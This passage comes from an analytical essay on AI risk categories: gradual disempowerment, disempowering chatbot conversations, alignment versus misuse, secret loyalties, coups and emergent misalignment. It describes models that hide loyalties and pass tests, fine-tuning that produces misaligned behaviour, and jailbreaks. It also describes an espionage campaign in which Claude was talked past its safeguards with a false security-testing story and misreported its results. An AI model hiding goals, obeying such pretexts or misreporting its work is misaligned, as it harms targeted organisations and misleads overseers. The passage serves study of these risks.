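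Culture also depends on people, because ideas have needed human minds to spread. This puts some limit on how harmful ideas can be, since a belief that kills its followers tends to lose the people who would spread it. If AI systems write much of what people read, choose what they see and keep them company, ideas could spread without that limit. People who grow attached to AI companions might also support giving AI systems property or political rights. People might gladly vote for these changes, which could weaken their explicit control.

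Such changes can reinforce one another. Voters might ask the government to protect human jobs. Companies that profit from replacing people would then have a reason to spend some of their profits on lobbying and on changing public opinion. If they succeeded, they would grow richer and could spend more the next time. This is why Kulveit's group doubted that people could simply notice the problem and stop it. *Position* warns that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, and that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough.

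### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

A year before Kulveit's paper, Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) challenged the assumption that an existential catastrophe has to be one sudden event. Toby Ord, a philosopher who wrote an influential book on the subject, had defined such a catastrophe as a single decisive moment. Kasirzadeh called this the decisive hypothesis and proposed an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until something triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compared this to climate change, where many minor emissions add up to a large effect.

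Kasirzadeh used systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another, to explain how small harms add up. A disturbance in one place spreads through connections and grows as other parts react to it. Past a critical threshold, the whole system changes abruptly. For example, one faulty trade can set off a chain of automated trades, and the failure of one power station can overload the next.

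Kasirzadeh imagined the year 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake video has made public debate almost impossible, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to make more dangerous germs. Governments watch everyone, which makes people trust them less. Each of these problems might be manageable alone, but together they leave society too fragile to withstand the next shock.

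Much of this scenario is ordinary misuse. It calls for a different way of adding up harms in the existing categories more than a new category, because a fraud or a fake video may do slightly more damage than its direct victims suffer. It also undermines another common division, between researchers who study present-day harms such as surveillance and those who study existential risk. If these small additional harms accumulate, the first group may already be reducing existential risk.

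| Account | What drives it | How it ends | Would AI that does what its users want prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like*, part one | AI pursues what people can measure | A slow loss of influence with no clear turning point | Christiano's account implies that it would |
| Kasirzadeh | Many social harms weaken institutions | A shock causes collapse | Only partly, because people cause many of the harms |
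| Kulveit's group | AI replaces people whom institutions used to need | People permanently lose influence, perhaps without a collapse | No |

The last column matters most for research agendas. In Christiano's view, alignment researchers were already working on the slow catastrophe and only had to take it seriously. Kulveit's group argued that people could lose control even if alignment research succeeded completely.

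### Would well-aligned AI warn people?

Several alignment researchers who discussed the paper online thought that good alignment would prevent most of this. Their objection also applies to Critch's story, because AI that served people well would warn them and might help them cooperate. On this view, an unwanted disaster that came without warning would suggest that people's AI hadn't been aligned.

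One reply described two imaginary groups that compete with the help of AI. Group A tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible. Group B gives its AI the same instruction but insists that its human members stay in charge. That condition handicaps B, so A wins, and by then A's members have handed everything over to the AI.

A critic answered that B need not be at much of a disadvantage. B's AI can seek power by the same methods as A's, as long as it leaves people to decide what to do with the resources in the end. Keeping people alive and informed would take few resources. Making the AI trustworthy might take extra time, but B would have to do it only once.

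The critic assumed that B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, and that the winner takes everything. Without a delay, B wins half the time. If B spends an extra month on safety, it wins only when it starts more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time. If the extra work also has only an even chance of succeeding, B's people end up in control in one case out of six. That is a terrible result, but it comes from a race to build AI that nobody had properly aligned. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a similar danger in 2013, and it doesn't require people to lose their jobs or influence gradually.

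The disagreement is largely about whether human control puts a company at a one-time or a continual disadvantage. A company that waits for a person to approve each decision will be slower every day than one that doesn't, but a company whose owners only set its aims and can replace its managers might lose very little. The critics are more convincing on this point, because owners have never needed to make every decision to profit from a company. But this kind of control protects the owners, and most people don't own AI companies.

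Another reply was that people may not want to hear the warning. One commenter suggested that an AI built to satisfy people's preferences won't supply wisdom they lack. Someone who prefers not to question a comforting belief may get an AI that doesn't challenge it, and that AI would still be doing what its user wants. Developers could instead build AI that nudges people towards wiser choices, but steering users conflicts with the goal of keeping them in control.

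### Owners and voters

The critics also pointed out that people would keep their legal powers. Shareholders own companies, AI systems can't own property, and voters can remove politicians who let things get obviously bad. They thought mass automation would probably leave a few people with most of the power. That would be very bad, but it differs from a world in which nobody is in control.

One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that legal powers often achieve less than they seem to. Shareholders already know little about what their companies are doing. As in Critch's story, a chief executive who stops doing harm may lose customers to competitors. Politicians tolerate systems that serve citizens badly because of pressures within and between parties, and between countries.

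The critics accepted much of this but noted that companies still make their shareholders rich. They wanted a story that was plausible at each step and ended with AI systems in charge, rather than dictators or billionaires. The co-author conceded that the paper hadn't properly explained how gradual disempowerment relates to an AI takeover. He or she was interested in gradual disempowerment partly because it might make a takeover more likely.

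Another commenter raised the example of retired people, who live on savings, investments and pensions, often comfortably. Evidently, people don't need to work to have money or political influence. But a pension is only as safe as the government and courts that enforce it, and these still depend on people who work. No country has yet had to keep its pension promises when almost everyone was retired.

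Neither side has shown that its outcome is more likely, and the difference affects what people should do. If a few owners would keep control, the remedies are to spread ownership and limit their power, which is roughly what Longview's 2026 call for proposals covered. If even the owners would eventually lose control, they have a selfish reason to support limits on AI. Mowshowitz took the second view in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He thought people would voluntarily hand over more and more power even if AI obeyed its users and developers, that humanity was unlikely to survive this for long, and that all the known remedies seemed horrible.

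### Conflict and differences between countries

A more academic critique, Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), argued that Kulveit's group and Kasirzadeh had both left out most of what sociologists know about how societies respond to new technology. In both accounts, society gives way as AI advances, and feedback only makes matters worse, although people who feel threatened by a change often act to slow it down.

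Jedlička described several ways in which this might happen. People act on what they believe about AI as well as on what it does, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. Those who lose their jobs may organise against those whose living depends on AI. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. The same technology may also spread at different speeds and with different results in different countries, because the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does and the Chinese government controls companies more tightly.

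The title refers to the "singularity", the supposed point at which AI progress becomes explosive. Jedlička thought a social upheaval might come first. If enough people believed such AI was close, their reaction could redirect or even prevent it.

This is a good criticism of the smooth decline that the gradual accounts describe, but the historical examples also support those accounts. The machine-breakers mostly failed, while the screenwriters had more success because the studios needed writers. Kulveit's group expects people to lose that kind of leverage. Protest may therefore work well early on and badly later, which is a reason to settle the rules while employers and governments still need people.

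The point about differences between countries has a similar weakness. A cautious country can keep its own policies only as long as it can sustain them, and Christiano had already warned that such countries might fall behind. Jedlička also conceded that events might follow the gradual accounts for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order for decades. The paper doesn't estimate how likely any of this is or offer a procedure for building better scenarios.

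### Measuring disempowerment in conversations

Most of this debate relies on reasoning about the future. The first large body of data came in January, when *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations between members of the public and Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. The Decoder reported that the conversations came from one week in December 2025. Douglas and Duvenaud, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, also worked on this study.

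Sharma and colleagues looked for something narrower than the loss of influence that Kulveit's group described. They counted people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they had false beliefs about reality, made value judgements that weren't really their own, or acted against their values. For example, if someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest, an AI might tell them that the forest is worthless scrub, pressure them into caring less about nature, or write a public comment for them that doesn't express their view.

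Losing a skill did not by itself count as disempowerment. People who rely on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars still go where they want.

An automated tool rated the conversations, so that the researchers didn't have to read users' messages without permission. It usually couldn't tell what a person did afterwards, so the study mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. The severe cases were rare:

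| What the tool looked for | Approximate rate of severe cases | Equivalent in 1.5 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1,150 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 6,000 | 250 |
| A vulnerable user, which may raise the risk | 1 in 300 | 5,000 |

The first two rates are from BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats*. Anthropic put the overall rate of severe disempowerment potential at 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, depending on the subject. Conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health carried more risk than technical ones. Even at 1 in 1,300, a service with 100 million daily conversations would have about 77,000 severe cases a day.

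In some alarming cases, Claude had confirmed elaborate stories of persecution and told users that people they knew were "toxic" or "narcissistic". Some users asked 50 or 100 times in one conversation what to say to a romantic partner, and seemed to send the answers word for word. Others called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Some regretted messages it had written for them, including one who wrote "It wasn't me", and others had acted on conspiracy theories that it had endorsed.

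Sharma and colleagues then examined conversations on which users had sent feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, especially after May 2025, when Anthropic released new models. The researchers couldn't say why. The models may have changed, or different kinds of people may have started sending feedback.

Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to conversations in general. Training on such ratings could therefore teach a model to disempower people, much as it can teach one to flatter them. The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training. Although it was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score.

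These ratings are the best evidence that people may not want an AI that warns them. But they are inconclusive, because a thumbs-up records how someone felt at the time, and the same person might prefer a franker adviser after thinking about it.

The study provides much less evidence on whether humanity is losing influence, because somebody who lets an AI write their love letters still has a job and a vote. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that Kulveit's group had described something more permanent and pervasive. They suggested that the two are connected because, before AI competes with people directly, teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone. If those teams win because they are faster, and their work reflects the AI's judgement more than the people's, economic and cultural work could drift away from human values while humans still hold the jobs.

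To test the main argument, researchers would need data on workers' share of national income, how much governments depend on taxing workers, and how often officials overrule an AI's advice. Duvenaud has pointed to a proposed Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would track how much influence people are losing. He has also described a project that would train language models only on text from before a certain date, such as 1950, and test how well they predict later events. Researchers might use such methods to compare the likely effects of policies today.

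### Research since the 2025 paper

By late 2026 the idea had spread well beyond the small group that named it. ICML accepted the position paper in 2025 and *Who's in Charge?* in 2026, so machine learning reviewers evidently regard the subject as part of their field. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, listed gradual loss of control separately from sudden loss of control and misuse. Gradual loss of control is unintentional, involves many people and systems, and has no simple chain of causes. Chin included the sudden version because companies usually test for it, and the gradual version because more people had come to consider it a credible catastrophic threat.

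Some of the new work proposes remedies. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) treats the problem as partly one of design and proposes a goal for AI systems that would preserve people's power to act. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) applies the Anthropic study to education by comparing existing lessons on using AI with the study's categories. It found that the lessons dealt better with false beliefs and outsourced decisions than with emotional attachment. The author warned that reading the study before making the comparison might have made the match look better than it was.

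Other researchers have studied the political side of gradual disempowerment. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) examines how short-sighted policymaking could contribute to it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) considers how people in the armed forces might cede authority to AI in steps too small to notice. It calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, and suggests that researchers follow the same institutions over several years to catch it early.

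That lack of a definition helps explain why the subject has attracted less work than misuse or sudden loss of control. For example, researchers have no agreed test for whether a ministry's officials still run it. The two-way split probably made the gap easier to overlook, since a slow loss of influence has no culprit or malfunction to investigate. But the Anthropic study shows that researchers can measure at least part of the problem once they have a name for it and access to a company's data.

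## Risks that belong to both categories

Some dangers fit both misuse and loss of control, unlike gradual disempowerment, which fits neither. They fit both because a person's intentions and an AI system's behaviour each contribute to the harm. If researchers file such a danger under only one category, people working on the other may miss it or even make it worse.

### When alignment helps the wrong person

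Karnofsky argued in 2016 that research on accidents would indirectly reduce the risk of misuse. In *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), the philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it might increase that risk. They consider a future AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work.

Better alignment lowers the risk that a powerful AI system takes over, but it raises the risk that a person uses the system to do so. A system whose goals differ from the ones its designers intended would have a reason to gather money, computers and influence, and to stop people from interfering, because these things help with almost any goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. If the system were capable enough, it could take over. If the designers solve this problem, the system reliably pursues the goals of whoever controls it, which gives that person enough power to dominate humanity.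 A would-be tyrant could hardly have carried out a long plan with a misaligned AI, because it might have abandoned the plan halfway through.

Both halves of the argument have critics. Some philosophers doubt that a misaligned AI would seek extreme power. They argue that a moderate amount might serve its goal as well, or that it might act on habits suited to particular situations instead of pursuing one goal everywhere. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that gaining extreme power might take a vastly superior system very little effort, and that power-seeking could be among the habits that survive training because they work. They claim only that the argument is credible.

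They also criticise a simple version of the second half, in which an aligned AI does whatever its operators want by definition, so misuse must follow. Whether misuse follows depends on whom the AI is aligned with. An AI aligned with one company's executives might harm everyone else, but one aligned with everybody whose interests matter morally would leave nobody out. So the conflict isn't logically necessary, though developers would still need a way to combine billions of people's conflicting interests.

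Other ways to prevent both AI takeover and human takeover using AI depend on how the AI is aligned. An AI might be aligned well enough not to seize power but not well enough to help someone else do it. Its goals might be limited in time and scope. Or it might share a person's goals today without adopting new ones when that person changes their mind. Such an AI would be less useful to a dictator, because long plans need revision, but it will gradually become misaligned as its owners' goals change.

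### What current techniques do

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that several current techniques probably don't avoid the conflict. The most common is learning from feedback, which developers use to make models helpful, honest and harmless. But people who want to misuse a model also want it to be helpful and honest. Training for harmlessness is supposed to prevent misuse, but users keep finding jailbreaks, and a small amount of further training can undo it.

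Another technique, representation engineering, changes a model's internal activity directly. For example, researchers find a pattern associated with honesty and strengthen it to make the model more honest. The same method can make a model more deceptive or more inclined to seek power.

The danger depends partly on who can use each technique. Anyone with an account can try a jailbreak, but retraining a model requires the company's permission or a copy of the model. Representation engineering requires access to the model's internal activity, which company staff have, as do people who steal a model or download a published one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider misuse by designers the most straightforward case, because designers have the skill to change a model's goals and a government could force them to do it.

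Some common aims of safety research can reduce the risk of losing control of an AI but increase the risk of misuse, or the reverse. Corrigibility lets people correct an AI after they have built it, but people who can correct its goals can also replace them with worse ones. An AI that firmly resisted misuse would be safer in a criminal's hands, but its developers might struggle to fix a mistake in it.

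The argument is least useful for judging what one more research project would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung compare aligned AI with AI that has had no alignment training, which would be nearly useless to someone planning an attack. But companies would do much of the alignment work even if every safety researcher stopped, for the commercial reasons that Critch gave. A new technique should be judged by whether it helps attackers more than it helps defenders, and they don't measure that. They call the matter "necessarily speculative" and accept that alignment may be worth pursuing even if it always increases misuse.

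They recommend more work that avoids giving anyone finer control over a model's behaviour, such as robustness, which keeps that behaviour stable under hostile inputs. They also expect most good governance to reduce both risks, since slower races, outside risk assessments and clear legal liability discourage carelessness of every kind. Publishing powerful models is harder to judge, because it helps both independent safety researchers and people who want to misuse the models.

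Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find it plausible that researchers overlooked this conflict partly because they studied misuse and misalignment as separate, abstract problems. But at least one group had noticed it. In 2022 the developers of constitutional AI, a form of learning from feedback in which an AI does the rating, wrote that their method would also make it easier to train "pernicious systems". They published it anyway, presumably because they thought the benefits outweighed the risk. Better categories might not have changed that judgement.

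### How one person could command an army

In a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described in detail how a small group of insiders could misuse obedient AI to stage a coup, even in an established democracy. They thought the most likely plotters would be leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

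Like Longview and Kulveit's group, they started from the fact that rulers depend on people who might refuse an order. AI loyal to one person could remove that dependence. An army wary of fully autonomous weapons might still adopt them in a hurry because a rival was doing so. Someone plotting a coup wouldn't need to control all of these weapons, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep the rest of the military from intervening.

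Someone could also seize power through exclusive access to advanced AI. Once AI does most AI research, the leading project might pull far ahead of its rivals, and its head might be able to use millions of expert AI systems to plan a coup, hack into military robots or design new weapons, without any human staff who could warn others.

Secret loyalty is the hardest of these dangers to classify. In the simplest version, a chief executive orders the company's AI researchers to build a model that will serve the executive when it matters and behave normally until then. The model passes its tests and helps to build the next one, which inherits the loyalty. Several generations later, the army buys drones that run on a descendant of the original model. The executive sees the drones as perfectly aligned, but for the generals they are what alignment researchers have long feared, machines that hide their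 goals, pass every test and wait for an opportunity to act. Researchers have already built small demonstrations of models that conceal a goal until they can act on it.

Bensinger's test is based on what the developers intended, so its result depends on who did the tampering, even though the drones would behave the same way regardless. If the chief executive did it, the developer arguably intended the coup, but if a junior engineer did it, the company did not.

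The remedies also overlap. Davidson and his co-authors recommended audits for hidden loyalties, openness about what models can do, monitoring, and security against tampering by insiders. All of these would also help against an AI that had acquired a bad goal by itself. The main difference is who can be trusted to apply them. A company's leaders can sensibly run a search for accidental faults, but they are among the suspects in a search for secret loyalties, so that search needs outside auditors or rules that no single leader can remove.

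A reader of the report raised a trade-off like Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's. Suppose that AI takeover has a 30% chance of happening and would destroy all the value of the future, while a human takeover would destroy only 10% of that value and certainly prevent AI takeover. The expected loss is then 30% without a coup and 10% with one, so preventing coups would do harm. But a plotter would have to hand the work to AI systems and remove the people who might check those systems, which would give misaligned systems an excellent chance to keep power for themselves. If the systems gave power back to the plotter, they were probably well aligned, and the chance of AI takeover was already low. Davidson has also argued that world rule by one person might be worse than rule by AI.

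### Misuse by the powerful

A broader survey of these dangers, Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies the worst possible outcomes of advanced AI. Martin counts as misuse any existential risk that comes from human decisions about AI rather than from AI acting against its operators. This definition is much wider than usual and includes several dangers that other writers call structural.

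| Type of disaster | Example | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | AI speeds up a crisis over Taiwan until nobody can stop it | Moderate | High |
| Stable totalitarianism | A surveillance state set up to stop terrorists becomes permanent | Low | Moderate to high |
| Decay | Linked AI systems fail together and the economy collapses | High | Moderate to low |

Martin based these ratings on first impressions, and thought war was the biggest threat because it has the clearest routes to mass destruction. Martin rated totalitarianism low on plausibility, partly because totalitarian states are rare. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar gave a reason to distrust that historical record, since past dictators needed willing helpers and future ones might not.

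Martin's definition also misses secret loyalties. Drones that turn on the army using them are acting against their operators, so the definition would not count this as misuse, even though the drones are obeying the person who planned the coup.

Martin noted that researchers had examined many of these scenarios less deeply than misaligned AI, and Davidson called coups much more neglected than AI takeover. The idea dates back to at least 2002, when Bostrom's list included a small group that controls the first superintelligence. The two-way split probably contributed to the neglect, since misuse researchers mostly focused on dangerous customers while alignment researchers focused on the model. Many of these researchers also worked for AI companies, and few employees would volunteer to study whether their own chief executive could stage a coup.

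### A narrow lesson with broad effects

A person can also cause misalignment, deliberately or through carelessness. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already trained to behave well, and trained it further on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security weakness the user hadn't asked for. They then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to programming. It sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence as a quick way to make money or called for the eradication of humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). This was the first report of emergent misalignment, which researchers later connected with reward hacking.

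The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley's group had selected, but only 6% on 48 questions it had fixed in advance.

Betley's group also ran two controls. A model trained on secure code stayed well behaved. A second model was trained on the same insecure code, but with requests saying it was for teaching, such as a computer security course, and it mostly stayed well behaved too. The weaknesses alone therefore didn't explain the result, which seemed to depend on whether the examples implied that the programmer was secretly harming the user.

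Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI soon reproduced the effect with other kinds of training in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained models on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice was asked for ten quick ways to make money, and it listed robbing a bank first. Training on good advice didn't have this effect. They also got broad misbehaviour from reinforcement learning, where the model saw no examples of bad answers and only received a higher score for giving them.

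Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the code experiment on four models, using the eight selected questions. Another AI scored the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers:

| Model | Before extra training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
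| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on insecure code did the most damage to all four models. But Qwen3 also lost 11 points after training on good code, so the extra training itself may have caused some of the harm to that model.

### Why it happens

One popular explanation is that the model adopts a character. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to compare GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice. One feature that became more active usually responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the badly trained versions behave better. They reasoned that a model learns to imitate many characters from the text it first trains on. Imitating a villain makes bad advice easier to produce, so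 training on bad advice strengthens that imitation, which then affects the model's answers to other questions.

The same feature also activates strongly on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. A user who tries to misuse a model and a developer who trains it on faulty data may therefore both be activating this feature.

Nadaf found signs of such a character in a smaller Qwen model before any bad training. Blocking the relevant internal activity throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. The teaching control didn't reduce misaligned answers in this model. Versions trained on insecure code gave them 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for versions trained on the same code for teaching. Implied intent only slightly affected the direction of the first training step.

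Costa and Vicente proposed that bad training also damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct. They had models answer a morality questionnaire as 100 different people. GPT-4o chose the most extreme options 19% of the time before training on insecure code and 73% after. Training on secure code also raised the rate, to 48%.

Domingues and colleagues think the cause is still open, because researchers have tested each explanation on different models and data. They compared eight downloadable models on 13 sets of training data and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They expressed each change as a share of the room the model had left to get worse:

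(new rate − old rate) ÷ (1 − old rate)

A model whose rate of deception rose from 20% to 60%, for example, would score 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for the most susceptible model to 0.001 for the least. The two newest models were the least affected, but the training method may not have reached much of the newest one's unusual internal structure.

The insecure-code data produced an average rate of zero on the eight questions from 2025, but discrimination rose by 0.18 on the new measure. A company that relied on those eight questions might therefore pass a model that has become worse in other ways.

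### Bad data by accident or design

A company could cause emergent misalignment by failing to check its training data. Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, or three-quarters of the code was insecure. They warned that someone could also cause it deliberately through services that let customers train a company's model on their own data. Wrong answers about car maintenance look harmless, so a filter for malicious material might let them through. The result would be much the same whether it came from the company's accident or the customer's misuse.

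The model may be easy to repair, no matter who damaged it. Wang and colleagues found that training the model on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misbehaviour, and that correct health advice worked nearly as well. But Domingues and colleagues report that some repairs only hide the problem. The repaired model passes the usual tests but still misbehaves when something in the conversation triggers it.

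Researchers had studied a problem closely related to emergent misalignment since at least 2023, showing that a little extra training, sometimes on harmless data, could make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. They were studying misuse, and testing a model with dangerous requests doesn't show how it responds to someone who says they are bored. The split may therefore have delayed the discovery of emergent misalignment, but not by much, since Betley's group reported it within two years. A simpler reason nobody had looked for it is that people didn't expect it.

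In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) found that a method they had tested on misalignment also made misuse harder. They calculated the direction in which each training example would push a model's internal settings and compared it with the direction of harmful answers. In the misalignment test, a random piece of insecure code was closer to the harmful answers than a random piece of secure code 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model and 60.4% in a Qwen model, where chance would give 50%. They then used the method to remove the most suspicious fifth of an ordinary set of more than 900,000 training examples. Models trained on the rest were up to 22% less vulnerable to an automated jailbreak.

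### A spying campaign run mostly by AI

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its model Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a few. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. It estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in only for a handful of important decisions. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards partly by telling it that it was doing legitimate security testing.

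Anthropic treated this as misuse. Its threat intelligence team, which investigates abusive customers, spent about ten days tracing the operation. The company banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its tools for detecting similar attacks.

Classifying the attack as misuse is reasonable, since people chose the targets and wanted the secrets, but Claude's behaviour mattered too. Its training was meant to make it refuse such work, yet it acted on a false story and broke into real organisations. It also misled the attackers by sometimes claiming to have working passwords that it didn't have, or presenting public information as secret, so they had to check its results. This is a small example of Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's trade-off, because a more honest and reliable model would have been more useful for spying.

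The OpenAI agents that broke into other companies in July 2026 did similar things without a spy directing them. Their victims might not have noticed the difference, but with no accounts to ban, OpenAI had to change how it isolated and monitored its own models.

### Two sets of remedies

The best defence of the categories is that they point to different remedies. As long as each points to a remedy, a case can belong to both misuse and misalignment and still leave people with a clear idea of what to do. Nuclear plants employ both guards and safety engineers, although sabotage concerns both. Google DeepMind's plan allowed for mixed cases, in which a developer would need both kinds of safeguard. For a poisoned model, a company can screen the customers who supply training data and test what the model has learned, without first deciding which category the incident belongs to.

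This defence works less well for secret loyalties, because the executive who assigns staff to both sets of remedies may be the person those staff need to stop. It also fails when a remedy for one risk makes the other worse. A team that checks only whether its new technique makes models more obedient will count greater obedience as a success even if it also makes misuse easier, and the people who might have objected work on misuse. To address this with little extra work, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that every technical paper on alignment include a short assessment of how irresponsible or malicious people might use its methods. They also want companies' safety tests to cover misuse by the model's designers and by anyone who steals it.
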